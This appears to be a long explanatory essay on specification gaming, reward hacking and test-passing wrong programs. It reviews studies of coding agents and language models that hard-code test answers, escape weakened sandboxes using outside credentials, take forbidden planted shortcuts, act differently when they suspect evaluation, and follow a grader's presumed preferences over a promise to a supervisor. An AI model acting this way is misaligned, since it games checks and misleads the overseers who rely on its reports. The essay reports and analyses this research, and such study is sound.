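Another possible remedy is to teach the model not to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The cheating rate of a model without the rules rose from 3% to 38% on ImpossibleBench's contest problems. The models with the rules also learned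 to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules. They still cheated less than the model without the rules on text tasks unlike the coding ones, but monitors caught a smaller share of their coding cheats.

### Figures from late 2026

The companies that develop the leading models now publish some figures themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that during training, cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of attempts at a large group of coding tasks, or one in 1,700. The rates for earlier models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, were between 0.12% and 0.44%.

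Attempts to cheat were far more common. On tasks shared by recent models, Anthropic's automatic classifier flagged 20% to 28% of runs, with Mythos 5.1 having the lowest rate. Whether a flagged action is bad often depends on the context, so these figures probably include some harmless behaviour. The classifier looks for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. Writing a lookup table from tests the model was given would not count, so 0.06% is not a rate of special-casing.

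Other late-2026 results concern tasks that are impossible, or nearly so, without breaking a rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from very hard hacking exercises, where the model must break into a target and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI planted a second copy of the text in the system that runs the test, where it was easier to reach but off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to get the planted copy 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted shortcuts, so a rate of zero is limited evidence about other tasks.

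Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, that it had deliberately weakened. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share in which each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
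|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Some of the improvement may appear only in tests. Suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Using a stray password also differs from writing code that recognises a test, although both get a task marked as done when it wasn't done as intended.

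### Do stronger models cheat more?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models in their study cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse in SpecBench. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but models with lower scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, had larger gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests.

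The two benchmarks measure different things. No honest solution can pass ImpossibleBench, so a high score requires both a tendency to cheat and the skill to find a trick that works. A weak model that tries to cheat and always fails gets a zero, the best possible score, just like a model that never tries. SpecBench tasks do have honest solutions, and stronger models are more likely to find them. Most of the gap in SpecBench comes from unfinished or badly connected programs, which weaker models write more often.

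The same two models could produce both results. Suppose, for example, that each model cheats only when it can't find an honest solution.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves an ordinary task honestly | 90% | 50% |
| Finds a working trick when it can't | 50% | 20% |
| Cheats successfully on ordinary tasks | 5% | 10% |
| Cheats successfully on impossible tasks | 50% | 20% |

The strong model gets stuck on 10% of ordinary tasks and finds a trick in half of those cases, so it cheats on 5% of ordinary tasks. The weak model gets stuck far more often and cheats on 10%. On impossible tasks, both models always get stuck, and the strong model looks worse because it is better at finding tricks.

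Mythos 5.1 shows a similar contrast. It had the lowest rate of rewarded cheating on Anthropic's coding tasks, about 0.06%, but went outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios designed to tempt it. The two rates measure different behaviours, so they aren't directly comparable, but a low rate in ordinary training doesn't guarantee a low rate when the model can't complete the task honestly. Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the blind spots of its main automated behaviour audit.

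However, a model's capability doesn't determine how willing it is to cheat. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2 are more capable than the models before them but took the forbidden shortcut much less often. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when training Astra on other tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

Faulty training tasks become harder to find in advance as models become more skilled. Anthropic audited tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen and found that about half rewarded cheating or allowed it. Its staff had checked some of these tasks with older models, which couldn't find the tricks that Mythos 5.1 later used. Anthropic has since acknowledged that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

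## When is a test-passing wrong program a case of specification gaming?

Researchers differed on which wrong programs they counted as cheating, which affects the rates in the previous section. Two definitions are standard.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its examples include King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat, and a student who copies someone else's homework. The definition doesn't require the system to know the intended outcome. Read literally, it covers every test-passing wrong program, including one with a single careless mistake.

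*Specification gaming examples in AI*, an earlier collection of cases, uses the term more narrowly, for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". That matches ordinary usage better, but it leaves open what makes a behaviour clearly a hack.

### Reward hacking as a conflict between two scores

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the score that the system actually optimises. A policy is a way of behaving, and J is the average score it earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

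J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

Suppose that in the initials example the proxy is the single test "Ada Lovelace" and the true reward is the number of correct outputs for the four names in the table. P1 to P4 all pass the test, but they get three, four, two and one of the names right, respectively. The definition requires the proxy to rank one program strictly above the other, and all four tie, so no two of them meet it. If these were the only programs available, a synthesizer could return P4 instead of P2 without reward hacking under this definition.

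The answer changes if the system can behave randomly, as a language model does when it samples its output. Suppose one system always returns P4, while another returns P2 half the time and a program that outputs nothing the other half. The first passes the test every time and gets one name right, while the second passes half the time but gets two names right on average. Training that rewards only passing the test would favour the first system, although the user would be better off with the second.

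Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the system can adopt any randomised policy, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result and a corrected version of a more hopeful one: for a finite set of policies, outside a degenerate case, some proxy always exists that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, doesn't give them all the same score, and is still safe from hacking.

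Almost any realistic test suite is therefore hackable. The definition describes a risk in the choice of score and doesn't identify which programs are hacks. It fits best where a search has made the bad exchange, as in SpecBench's compiler task, where the search replaced a real compiler with a table of stored answers.

Another definition, by Laidlaw and co-authors, is based on the result of optimisation. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before optimisation. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. A flawed program that still improves on the starting point would not count as gaming.

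None of these definitions requires the system to know what the user wanted. Khalifa and colleagues likewise say that reward hacking in their experiments needs a loophole but no hidden agenda. They contrast it with scheming, in which a model strategically pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

### GenProg and other hard cases

Some of the best-known cases involve programs that evolved by random variation and selection, which require no knowledge of the intended purpose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from the researchers who witnessed them.

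MIT Lincoln Labs tried the repair system GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, but not whether they were the numbers from the input. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. This meets the 2020 definition, and it also fits Laidlaw's idea of doing worse than the starting point, since the faulty program had sorted some lists correctly.

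In another project, a limit on processor time was supposed to stop runaway programs. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so stayed within the limit.

One experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched target files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing. The others therefore got perfect scores without doing anything to cause them. It would be odd to say that these others had gamed the specification, even though they passed the check and failed at the task.

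The program that deleted the files is also not consistent in the sense used here, because it never produced the required outputs. The same is true of a language model that edits its tests. Some researchers call this reward tampering and treat it separately, but Skalse and colleagues regard it as a special case of reward hacking. Gaming and test-passing wrong programs therefore overlap, but neither category contains the other.

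Other cases are harder to classify. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and most of the tests. Some of the programs solved small inputs by trying every possibility but returned a fixed answer, such as 0, for large inputs because that answer was usually right. Gabor and colleagues call these programs heuristic solutions and classify them as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. They allow that such a program might be a reasonable best effort.

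That decision has a large effect on the figures. On the 145 problems with clear tests, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hard-coded answers in 2.1% of runs and wrote heuristic solutions in 20.7%. Its rate of cheating is about 2% if only hard-coding counts and about 23% if heuristic solutions count too. It helps to consider whether the program hides its limits. If a comment states that the answers for large inputs are guesses, the user knows they may be wrong. If the program presents the guesses as a solution, she is in much the same position as someone with P4.

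Khalifa and colleagues give examples of honest mistakes that can look like hacks in the test results. One program was supposed to add up the time covered by repeated poisonings in a game. It was a real attempt at the general problem, but it handled overlaps incorrectly, and none of the three visible tests contained an overlap. Another function was supposed to return the largest number below n that divides n. Its visible tests used 3 and 7, which are both prime, so the right answer was 1 each time. The model wrote a function that always returned 1, with a comment that this overrode the implementation to make the test pass. Without the comment, the code would still look like P4, but there would be less evidence of how it came about.

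| Case | Passes the check? | Does what the user wants? | Clearly a hack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 (first character and the one after the first space) | Yes | On plain two-word names | No |
| P4 (always "AL") | Yes | On one name | Yes, judging by the code |
| Sorting program that returns an empty list | Yes | Only if the input is empty | Yes |
| Program that deletes the target files | Only by disabling the check | No | Yes |
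| Exact on small inputs, fixed guess on large ones | Often | On small inputs and lucky large ones | Disputed |
| General solution with a missed edge case | Yes | On most inputs | No |

Unlike the clear hacks in the table, P3 is an attempt at the general task, and another user might have wanted its rule. People also find it easy to call the empty list a hack because they already know what sorting is for. When the user's purpose is unclear, as it is between P1 and P2 after one example, there is no agreed purpose for the program to defeat.

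### What a gap in the test scores can prove

Reading every program is slow, so researchers want to measure gaming from test scores. Zhao and colleagues, who built SpecBench, count any gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking. They argue that their held-out tests add no requirements beyond the written specification, so any program that met it would pass them.

This argument shows that a program with a gap is wrong, but not why. Zhao and colleagues say that the most common failure, building features that don't work together, is not deliberate hacking. They also present the gap as a direct application of Skalse and colleagues' framework, which is not quite right. Suppose an agent improves a program from passing 50% of the visible tests and 40% of the held-out ones to passing 100% and 60%. The gap grows from 10 points to 40, but the program does better on both sets of tests,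 so the change is not reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition.

Khalifa and colleagues write that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking", because ordinary errors can produce the same result.

In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues tested three coding agents and found 14 programs that passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. They reviewed these by hand and classified seven as reward hacks, three as heuristic solutions and four as honest attempts. Three of the honest attempts were too slow, and one missed an edge case. Five of the seven hacks came from problems with faulty or overly strict tests. Only two of the nine programs from problems with clear tests were hacks.

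Held-out tests also missed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, which passed every test because the tests contained too few inputs that would make them fail. Some programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so a gap between visible and held-out scores would not have identified them either.

The size of the gap may be more informative than its existence. In EvilGenie, each of the honest attempts failed just one held-out test. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern on a larger scale in *BAITBENCH*, which gave seven AI agents small prediction tasks with a shortcut planted in the public test data. In one task, the rows came from users or devices, each with its own hidden offset. The same ones appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up their past values instead of predicting from the measurements. The held-out data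 had new users, for whom the lookup was useless.

Two language models judged whether each run was reward hacking and answered yes in 57.1% of their verdicts. The table compares the drop in performance from public to held-out data.

| Measure | Verdict | Median drop | Runs that did worse on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hacking | 25 points | 96.3% |
| Accuracy | Not hacking | 0.5 points | 69.4% |
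| Prediction error | Hacking | 1.005 | 100% |
| Prediction error | Not hacking | 0.012 | 72.4% |

Around 70% of the runs that the judges cleared of hacking still did slightly worse on the held-out data, so if any gap counted as hacking, most of these runs would too.

However, these figures can't show how reliably a large gap indicates hacking, because the judges saw the held-out scores. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison a coherence check. The problem is larger than they say, because the judges were told that the characteristic gap on held-out data was enough for a verdict of hacking, even if the code itself was clean. Some of the difference in the table therefore follows from how hacking was defined. An independent test would need judges who saw the code and the record of the run but not the held-out scores.

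*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) detects hacking directly instead of inferring it from scores. Language models play text games with access to a simulated file system, where the researchers plant shortcuts such as a hidden file with the solution. Software records a hack whenever the model opens the file. This gives a definite answer without a judge, but it detects only the use of planted shortcuts, and it counts opening the file as a hack even if the model ignores the contents. The results also depend on the type of shortcut. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of its runs.

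The held-out score is more useful than knowing whether the system gamed the tests to someone who is only deciding whether to use a program, because a wrong program does the same damage either way. The cause matters more for predicting what the system will do on its next task or after the user improves the tests.

### Are ambiguity and gaming the same problem?

There is a good case for calling test-passing wrong programs specification gaming, since both depend on behaviour that a finite set of tests leaves open. P4 could come from a synthesizer that returns the shortest program, or from a language model that read the test and copied the answer. The code would be identical, and the user would be equally badly off.

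Unclear specifications also seem to encourage hacking. In nine of the EvilGenie problems, the tests contradicted the task description or accepted only one of several valid answers. The agents hard-coded answers far more often on these problems:

| Agent | Problems with clear tests (145) | Ambiguous problems (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% |
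| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% |

The 44.4% is four programs out of only nine problems, but the difference is large. For at least one problem, the expected answers followed no rule, so it was almost impossible to pass without hard-coding them or changing the tests. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may also be more willing to hard-code an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is plainly false.

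BaitBench gives some idea of how much a clearer request reduces hacking. Its basic instructions were to get the best score, and they didn't specify whether the predictions had to work for new users. Looking up a user's past values would be a sensible method if the same users kept coming back. When Prasad and colleagues added a rule warning against such shortcuts, the overall hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell much further, from 62.2% to 37.8%, so an unclear request may explain a good part of its behaviour but little of the other agents'.

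The argument against treating them as one problem is that adding examples affects them differently. Each well-chosen example reduces the ambiguity, and the two longer names would rule out all of the four initials programs except P2. But a system that copies answers from the tests can copy the new ones too, as long as it can see them.

A story in Lehman and colleagues' collection shows this kind of adaptation in a system with no intentions. The researcher Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop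 copying themselves during the test.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster outside it. The problem stopped only when Ofria tracked copying speeds through each line of descent in the normal environment. More representative tests would have been the right fix for an ambiguous specification, but they weren't enough here because selection kept favouring whatever got past the current test.

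A language model can also take account of what it believes about the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. GenProg wasn't reward-seeking when it produced the empty list, because it has no beliefs about its tests.

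Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval and a model that pursues the developers' intent behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, to give them different beliefs about the grader. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If each copy then does what its own grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader.

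The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
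| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The team also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model followed the grader's preference more often as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and company leaders, its choices changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to instructions in general.

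These results support the argument that gaming can persist after training that would resolve an ambiguity. The usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong rule is to train it on more varied cases, where the wrong and right rules lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail with reward-seeking. As long as the model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it earns full reward on the new cases too, so training does not penalise the reward-seeking.

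This evidence is limited because the versions of o3 had no safety training, the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the tests measured coding style and broken promises, not wrong programs. The late version broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a reward-seeking model can behave well when it expects a good check. If it believed that the grader would try "Vincent van Gogh", it would have good reason to write a program that handles that name, so the concern is with names that it believes no one will check.

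## Which further questions and tests expose a wrong program?

Only a new input can expose a wrong program that has passed every test so far. Finding one at random may take hundreds of tries, and a spreadsheet user would have to type the correct output for each. A synthesizer can spare her most of that work by looking for inputs on which the programs that pass every test so far give different outputs.

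### Distinguishing inputs

A distinguishing input is one on which two programs that fit the examples give different outputs. At least one of them must be wrong on that input, so learning the correct output always rules out a program.

Jha and co-authors built a synthesizer on this idea in 2010. As Mayer and colleagues describe it, the system generates two programs that fit the examples and an input on which they differ. An oracle, such as the user or a trusted older program, gives the correct output for that input. The synthesizer adds the answer to its examples, discards the programs that contradict it and looks for another pair. It can stop when all the remaining programs agree on every input.

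In the initials example, P1 to P4 all turn "Ada Lovelace" into "AL", and the user wants P2, which returns the first letters of the first and last words. Suppose the synthesizer first compares P2 with P4, which always returns "AL". They differ on "Grace Hopper", and the user's answer, "GH", eliminates P4. P2 and P3 differ on "Vincent van Gogh", and her answer, "VG", eliminates P3. P1 and P2 differ on "Ursula K. Le Guin", and her third answer, "UG", eliminates P1, leaving only P2.

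The method can find the right program only if it is among the candidates. A user who wanted "UL" for "Ursula K. Le Guin" would get no program, but that is better than getting a wrong one because she would know that something is missing.

### Questions from the user's own data

FlashProg, the interface that Mayer and colleagues built for FlashFill and similar tools, takes its distinguishing inputs from the file the user is working on. The user presumably knows what output she wants for her own data, but generated inputs can be meaningless strings with no output she would consider right.

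In FlashProg's main example, the user extracts pieces of text from a document by highlighting a few of them. FlashProg creates ten rival programs by replacing parts of the top-ranked program with highly ranked alternatives, such as a different rule for where a piece of text ends. It runs them on the document and finds the first place where a rival selects different text from the top-ranked program. It then asks the user which selection is right, with "nothing" as a third option. If she picks a selection, it becomes a new positive example. If she picks "nothing", both selections become negative examples. Either way, the synthesizer searches again using the new examples.

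Mayer and colleagues demonstrate this on a bibliography from which the user wants a list of individual authors. FlashProg asks whether one name should be "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards", and whether the word "and" belongs in the output. After two rounds, it produces a correct program.

Every answer removes at least one program, so the questions eventually end. Mayer and colleagues say the number of rounds could be exponential in theory, but in their user study and most of their other tests it never exceeded five for any one field. FlashProg considers only ten alternatives, so the right answer may be missing from the options. In that case, the user can highlight an example herself.

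Questions drawn from a file can only reveal where candidate programs disagree on that file. That is enough for a program the user will run once, but not for one she will use again. The program that found links in the "pictures" directory by counting slashes was right on every row of that week's list. A program that looked for the word "pictures" would have given the same outputs, so no question about that list could have separated the two. A made-up link with six slashes in another directory would have separated them.

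### Choosing the most informative question

The initials example used three questions, but one would have been enough. All four programs give different outputs for "Ursula K. Le Guin", so asking about that name first would have shown which program was right.

Information theory provides a way to compare questions before asking them. If an answer has probability q, receiving it provides log₂(1/q) bits of information. An answer with probability 1/2 provides one bit, and an answer with probability 1/4 provides two. The expected information from a question is the average over its possible answers,

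Σ q log₂(1/q).

These are the figures when the four programs are equally likely. The last column gives the information gained from the most probable answer, which is the least the question can provide.

| Input | Possible answers | Expected bits | Guaranteed bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace Hopper | GH (3/4), AL (1/4) | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Vincent van Gogh | VG (1/2), Vv (1/4), AL (1/4) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Ursula K. Le Guin | UKLG, UG, UK, AL (1/4 each) | 2 | 2 |

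Asking for the correct output for "Ursula K. Le Guin" identifies the program at once, because each of the four programs gives a different output. The answer provides the two bits needed to pick one of four equally likely programs. "Grace Hopper" is a poor question because the likely answer, "GH", leaves three programs possible.

SYNTRA, the 2025 method that has a language model judge the outputs, would choose the same name, but its rule is to maximise the number of candidates eliminated in the worst case. The two rules can lead to different questions. Suppose eight programs are equally likely. One question splits them into two groups of four, and another splits them into a group of five and three single programs. The first always eliminates four programs but provides only one bit of information. The second may eliminate only three, but it provides 1.55 bits on average. A user who wants the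 fewest questions in the long run would usually do better with the second.

### A language model as the prior

Candidate programs are rarely equally likely, and a general-purpose language has too many of them to list. Chan and Cotterell handle both problems with an algorithm that uses a language model as the prior over them.

The algorithm first assembles a pool of test inputs, 64 in the main experiments. Two programs that give the same outputs on the whole pool count as one candidate, since no question from the pool could distinguish them. Given the starting examples, the language model writes 64 programs. The algorithm discards any that don't fit the examples and weights the rest according to the probability the model assigned to each before any questions.

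The next question is the input x that maximises

H(C) − Σ p(y | x) H(C | x, y).

C is the unknown correct candidate, H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, and the sum runs over the possible answers y. The formula subtracts the average uncertainty after the question from the uncertainty before it. Chan and Cotterell prove that this difference equals the expected information in the answer, so with equal weights it gives the figures in the table above.

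After each answer, the algorithm removes the programs that gave a different output. If too few useful programs are left, the language model writes new ones with all the answers so far in its prompt. When one candidate has more than half of the total weight, the algorithm stops and returns it.

Chan and Cotterell also prove a limit on the number of questions, T. Let p be the correct candidate's share of the weight at the start, and suppose that p is no more than 1/2 and that every answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits. Then

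T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If p is one in a thousand and each answer provides at least one bit, nine questions are enough. If each answer provides only half a bit, the limit is 18. For comparison, a program with that prior probability needed 217 random examples to certify an error rate of at most 5%. The pool still has to contain about 217 inputs for the same certificate, but the user only has to answer nine questions about them. The computer runs the candidates on the rest.

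The limit concerns only when the algorithm stops, and the algorithm can stop at the wrong program. Chan and Cotterell show that it returns a wrong candidate if and only if some wrong candidate started with more weight than the correct one and fits every answer given.

This can happen before the user has answered anything. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 70% of people who turn "Ada Lovelace" into "AL" want P2 and 30% want P1, and that the prior matches these proportions. P2 has more than half the probability, so the algorithm returns it without asking a question, even to the people who want P1. Asking about "Ursula K. Le Guin" would have shown which program the user wants. A higher threshold, such as 95%, would make the algorithm ask that question, but it would also lead to more questions in other cases.

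### How well the algorithm works in practice

Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on CodeARC, a set of 1,114 hidden Python functions. The solver must reproduce each function from one or ten examples of its behaviour, and may request outputs for further inputs until it has 30 examples in total. They compared their algorithm with an agent in which the same language model chose its own inputs and decided when to stop. Unlike the algorithm, the agent could also submit two attempts for checking along the way.

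The table gives the results for four of the six models when they started with one example.

| Model | Accuracy, agent | Accuracy, algorithm | Examples used, agent | Examples used, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

The largest gain in accuracy was 22 percentage points, for Olmo3-7B with ten starting examples. The largest saving was 10.5 examples, for Qwen2.5-7B with one starting example. Ministral-8B was less accurate with the algorithm than without it.

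These are small models, and the best result, from Qwen2.5-32B with ten starting examples, was only 41.5%. In 13% to 49% of the runs that started with one example, depending on the model, the language model wrote no program that fitted all the answers. In another 34% to 63%, the algorithm settled on a wrong program. Chan and Cotterell found that the prior was badly miscalibrated, with the top-weighted candidate right far less often than its weight implied. Runs that returned a program had used only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the one they started with, so most of these wrong programs were chosen after only one or two questions.

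Asking questions raised accuracy by 2 to 12 points over returning the heaviest candidate without any. Questions picked at random from the pool provided about half as much guaranteed information as carefully chosen ones, but runs that used them needed only about one extra example and were similarly accurate. Chan and Cotterell explain that a run succeeds mainly if the language model has written a correct program, which any sensible series of questions will then find. Accuracy rose as the model wrote more programs, and it was still rising at 256, the most they tried.

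A stronger model should write the correct program more often, but the algorithm may be hard to use with the leading models. It needs the probability that the model assigns to each piece of a program's text, and companies that offer models only as an online service may not reveal these probabilities.

### When people choose the examples themselves

Most programming-by-example tools don't help the user find inputs that expose a wrong program. Mayer and colleagues point out that the user has to work out why the synthesizer is going wrong, then invent an example that rules out the mistake.

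*The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* tested how well people can do this. Thirty participants, mostly graduate students, each typed example strings to convey patterns of 0s and 1s to two synthesizers. One synthesizer chose at random among the patterns that fit the examples, while the other used pragmatic inference, which assumes that the user picked helpful examples. Half of the participants could give only positive examples, which are strings the pattern should match, and the rest could also give negative examples, which are strings it should not match.

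| Examples allowed | Success with random choice | Success with pragmatic inference |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 48.3% | 95% |
| Positive and negative | 96.7% | 98.3% |

Positive examples can't rule out a pattern that is too general. One of the possible patterns matches any string of 0s and 1s, so it fits every positive example. Other patterns match very few strings, such as the pattern for exactly two 0s, which matches only "00". In 23.3% of the positive-only tasks with the random-choice synthesizer, participants ran out of positive examples and still failed.

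A negative example can rule out the general pattern immediately, but when both kinds were available, people began with a positive example in 86.6% of tasks. They also found negative examples mentally demanding to produce.

The 48.3% is not an estimate for real products, which rank the fitting programs instead of choosing one at random. But the participants also had an advantage that FlashFill users lack. They were given the exact pattern and saw the synthesizer's current guess after each example, so they could compare the two and look for a string that only one of them matched.

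### Generated tests and the missing right answers

Computers can generate thousands of inputs for the missing tests, but a test also needs an expected output, and often nobody provides one. Software researchers call this the oracle problem.

*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) studied how automatically generated tests affect program repair, using 224 bugs from four Java projects. The repair system, Nopol, changes or adds conditions in the code until the tests pass. The test generator, EvoSuite, runs the faulty program on new inputs and records whatever it returns as the expected output. This output is right unless the bug affects it, in which case the test passes only if the repaired program returns the same wrong output.

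In one of their examples, a function should add 1 to any whole number from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from all others, but a bug makes it also subtract 1 from 5, 6 and 7. The table shows two repairs that pass different sets of hand-written tests.

| Inputs in the hand-written tests | Repair adds 1 to | Remaining fault | Generated test | Effect of the generated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 7, 10 | 1 to 9 | 8 and 9 used to work and are now wrong | 8 should give 7 (right) | Rejects the repair and leads to the correct one |
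| 0, 1, 6, 8 | 1 to 6 | 7 is still wrong | 7 should give 6 (wrong) | Accepts the repair and protects the bug |

In the first row, the repair breaks something that used to work, and a recording of the old behaviour exposes this. In the second, the repair is incomplete, and a recording of the old behaviour doesn't contain the correct output for 7, because the old program never produced it.

Yu and colleagues tried to filter out the wrong tests. Their method adds the generated tests one at a time and runs Nopol again after each. If Nopol can no longer find a repair within a time limit, the method discards the test, on the assumption that it contradicts the hand-written ones. The method would remove a test with input 5 and expected output 4, since no simple condition could satisfy both it and the hand-written tests. It would keep the test with input 7 and expected output 6, because the incomplete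 repair already passes it.

Nopol found repairs for 42 of the bugs. Generated tests, with their expected outputs corrected using the developers' fixed version, exposed faults in 26 of those repairs. Nineteen of the faulty repairs broke something that used to work and 13 were incomplete, with six having both faults. The researchers read the remaining 16 repairs and found only two correct, so the generated tests had missed 14 wrong repairs even with corrected expected outputs.

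When the generated tests guided the repair without having their outputs corrected, they reduced new breakage in 16 of the 19 cases but did very little for incomplete fixes. Yu and colleagues argue that any method that relies on such tests has this limit, however well it filters them, because the only tests that concern the faulty behaviour are wrong.

A partial oracle can come from a few sources. Some behaviour, such as a crash or an illegal use of memory, is wrong in any program, and Yu and colleagues mention a tool that rejects repairs that show it. They describe another tool that generates inputs on which a repair changes the program's behaviour and asks people for the right outputs, as in the distinguishing-input method. A language model can also derive expected outputs from a written description, but its tests may repeat any mistake it made in interpreting that description.

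### Does a formal specification remove the problem?

A proof that a program meets a formal specification covers every input, but the specification can still omit part of what the user wants.

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs met them. A proof checker accepted or rejected each result. Between them, the nine models solved 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Newer models would probably solve more, but any faults in the specifications would remain.

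The researchers inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source of tasks. They found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, mostly made by a language model from another formal language or from ordinary code. The sample was small and included only tasks that a model had solved. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they may be less common in the benchmark as a whole. The 15% also reflects the quality of automatic translation more than the quality of specifications that experts write by hand.

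One weak specification was for convolution, a standard way of combining two lists of numbers. It required only that the result have the right length, so a list of zeros of that length would satisfy it.

Another was meant to describe a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required the result to be in order, and it required that

x is in the result ⇔ (x is in the input and x occurs exactly once in the result).

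One of the models returned an empty list for every input and proved that it satisfied this reasonable-looking specification. With an empty result, the left side is false for every x. The right side is also false, because nothing occurs once in an empty list, so the two sides always agree and the condition holds. GenProg had also made a faulty sorting program return an empty list, but it only had to pass a handful of tests, while this proof covers every possible input.

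The condition "x occurs exactly once" is in the wrong place. It should be a separate requirement for every x in the input, but inside the brackets it only restricts what may appear in the result and doesn't require anything to appear. Any ordered selection from the input without repeats is therefore acceptable.

An ordinary example would have exposed this, and the file contained one in a comment that the proof checker ignored. In that example, a list with repeated numbers becomes 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123. An example determines the whole output for one input, while this specification determined part of the output for every input, so each can catch errors that the other misses.

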